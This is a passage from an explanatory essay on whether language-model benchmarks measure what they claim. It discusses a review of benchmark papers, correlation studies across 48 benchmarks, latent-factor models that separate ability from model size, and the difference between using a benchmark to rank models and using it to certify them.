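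Bean and colleagues examined how benchmark designers deal with this. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new language model benchmarks. Keywords reduced these to 2,189 papers and an AI model to 522, of which 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The reviewers found that:

- 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
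- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.
- 35.2% compared their results with those of similar benchmarks.

The 53.4% is a high estimate because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The low figure for statistical tests is also a problem for Hardt's position, because readers cannot tell which places in a ranking are reliable without such tests. Two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between these percentages mean little.

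### Do tests of one ability agree with each other?

If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, their rankings of models should agree more with each other than with rankings from tests of knowledge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the ability or safety property each is supposed to measure, then correlated the rankings within and between groups. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four whose answer format had distorted the results, leaving 48.

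Benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning or knowledge, agreed well with each other, but often agreed just as well with benchmarks of other capabilities. Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in models' answers to individual questions. They predicted held-out answers first from one underlying trait per model, then from a separate trait for each benchmark. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, using separate traits improved predictions by 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks. Because the gain was no larger for the mixed pairs, treating reasoning and knowledge as different abilities had no added benefit.

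By contrast, scores on safety benchmarks, such as those for bias or for refusing harmful requests, often correlated weakly with scores on others in the same group, and some correlations were negative. This may mean that some tests are poor, or that their designers meant different things by "bias".

BBQ, often the only bias test that companies report for new models, seems to belong with reasoning tests instead. It gives short passages and asks questions that invite a stereotype. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by an average of 0.15. By contrast, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse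 harmless requests, fitted its own category better than any capability category the study tested.

Desai and colleagues found that, among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. When they distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, a shared subject no longer helped predict similar rankings. Agreement between two tests that use the same kind of grader is therefore weak evidence that they measure the same ability.

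### One ability, or just size

Scores on reasoning and knowledge tests can be highly correlated even if the tests measure different things. Among children, height correlates with spelling ability because both increase with age. Similarly, larger language models tend to do better on most tests. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for such a general factor.

Latent-factor models, which psychologists developed for human abilities, try to separate these influences. They describe the score of model i on benchmark j as

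xᵢⱼ = aⱼ + λⱼ₁fᵢ₁ + λⱼ₂fᵢ₂ + … + eᵢⱼ

Here each f is the model's level of an ability that nobody observes directly, each λ is how much the benchmark depends on that ability, a is the benchmark's baseline and e is measurement error. Researchers estimate the abilities from correlations between benchmarks.

Kearns's (2025) master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that inferring language models' abilities from patterns in their benchmark scores goes wrong because the strongest "ability" found is largely a stand-in for model size. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, ignore measurement error, so the abilities they find fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences the abilities, and the abilities determine the scores, apart from error.

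Kearns fitted all three kinds of statistical model to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard. His own model fitted the data better than the ordinary factor model after allowing for complexity, and it removed the dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law method did. Those benchmarks were all subtasks of one suite, BIG-Bench Hard, so this is only early evidence that the abilities extend further. The method also requires the size of each language model, which many companies keep secret.

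Zhang and colleagues also found a dominant factor that rises with the computing power used in pretraining. They call it a model's potential and think a good comparison should reveal it, whereas Kearns regards such a factor as an obstacle to measuring separate abilities. Statistics cannot settle this disagreement, because it depends on whether the user wants the strongest model overall or needs to know what a particular model is good at.

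### Where defenders and critics part

Hardt agrees with Raji and colleagues more than their tone suggests. Both accept that benchmarks help researchers compare methods, and neither thinks a score on one dataset describes a model's general ability. But Hardt wants to make comparisons fairer, for example through equal practice, while Raji and colleagues want narrower claims and more methods besides benchmarks.

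Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to identify the better model, and using it as a certificate, to establish that a model is good enough for some purpose. A benchmark can work as a compass even if its scores are unreliable as absolute levels. Each use is a claim about which decisions a score can support, so the same dataset may serve well for one and badly for the other.

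Most of Hardt's evidence is about using benchmarks to rank models, while most of the critics' objections are to using them to measure ability. A company conflates the two when it presents a high rank as proof of ability. A software project that wants to accept AI-written patches, for example, needs to know how many of them its maintainers would approve. In METR's study, the tests could have ranked the five models correctly and still greatly overstated that number.
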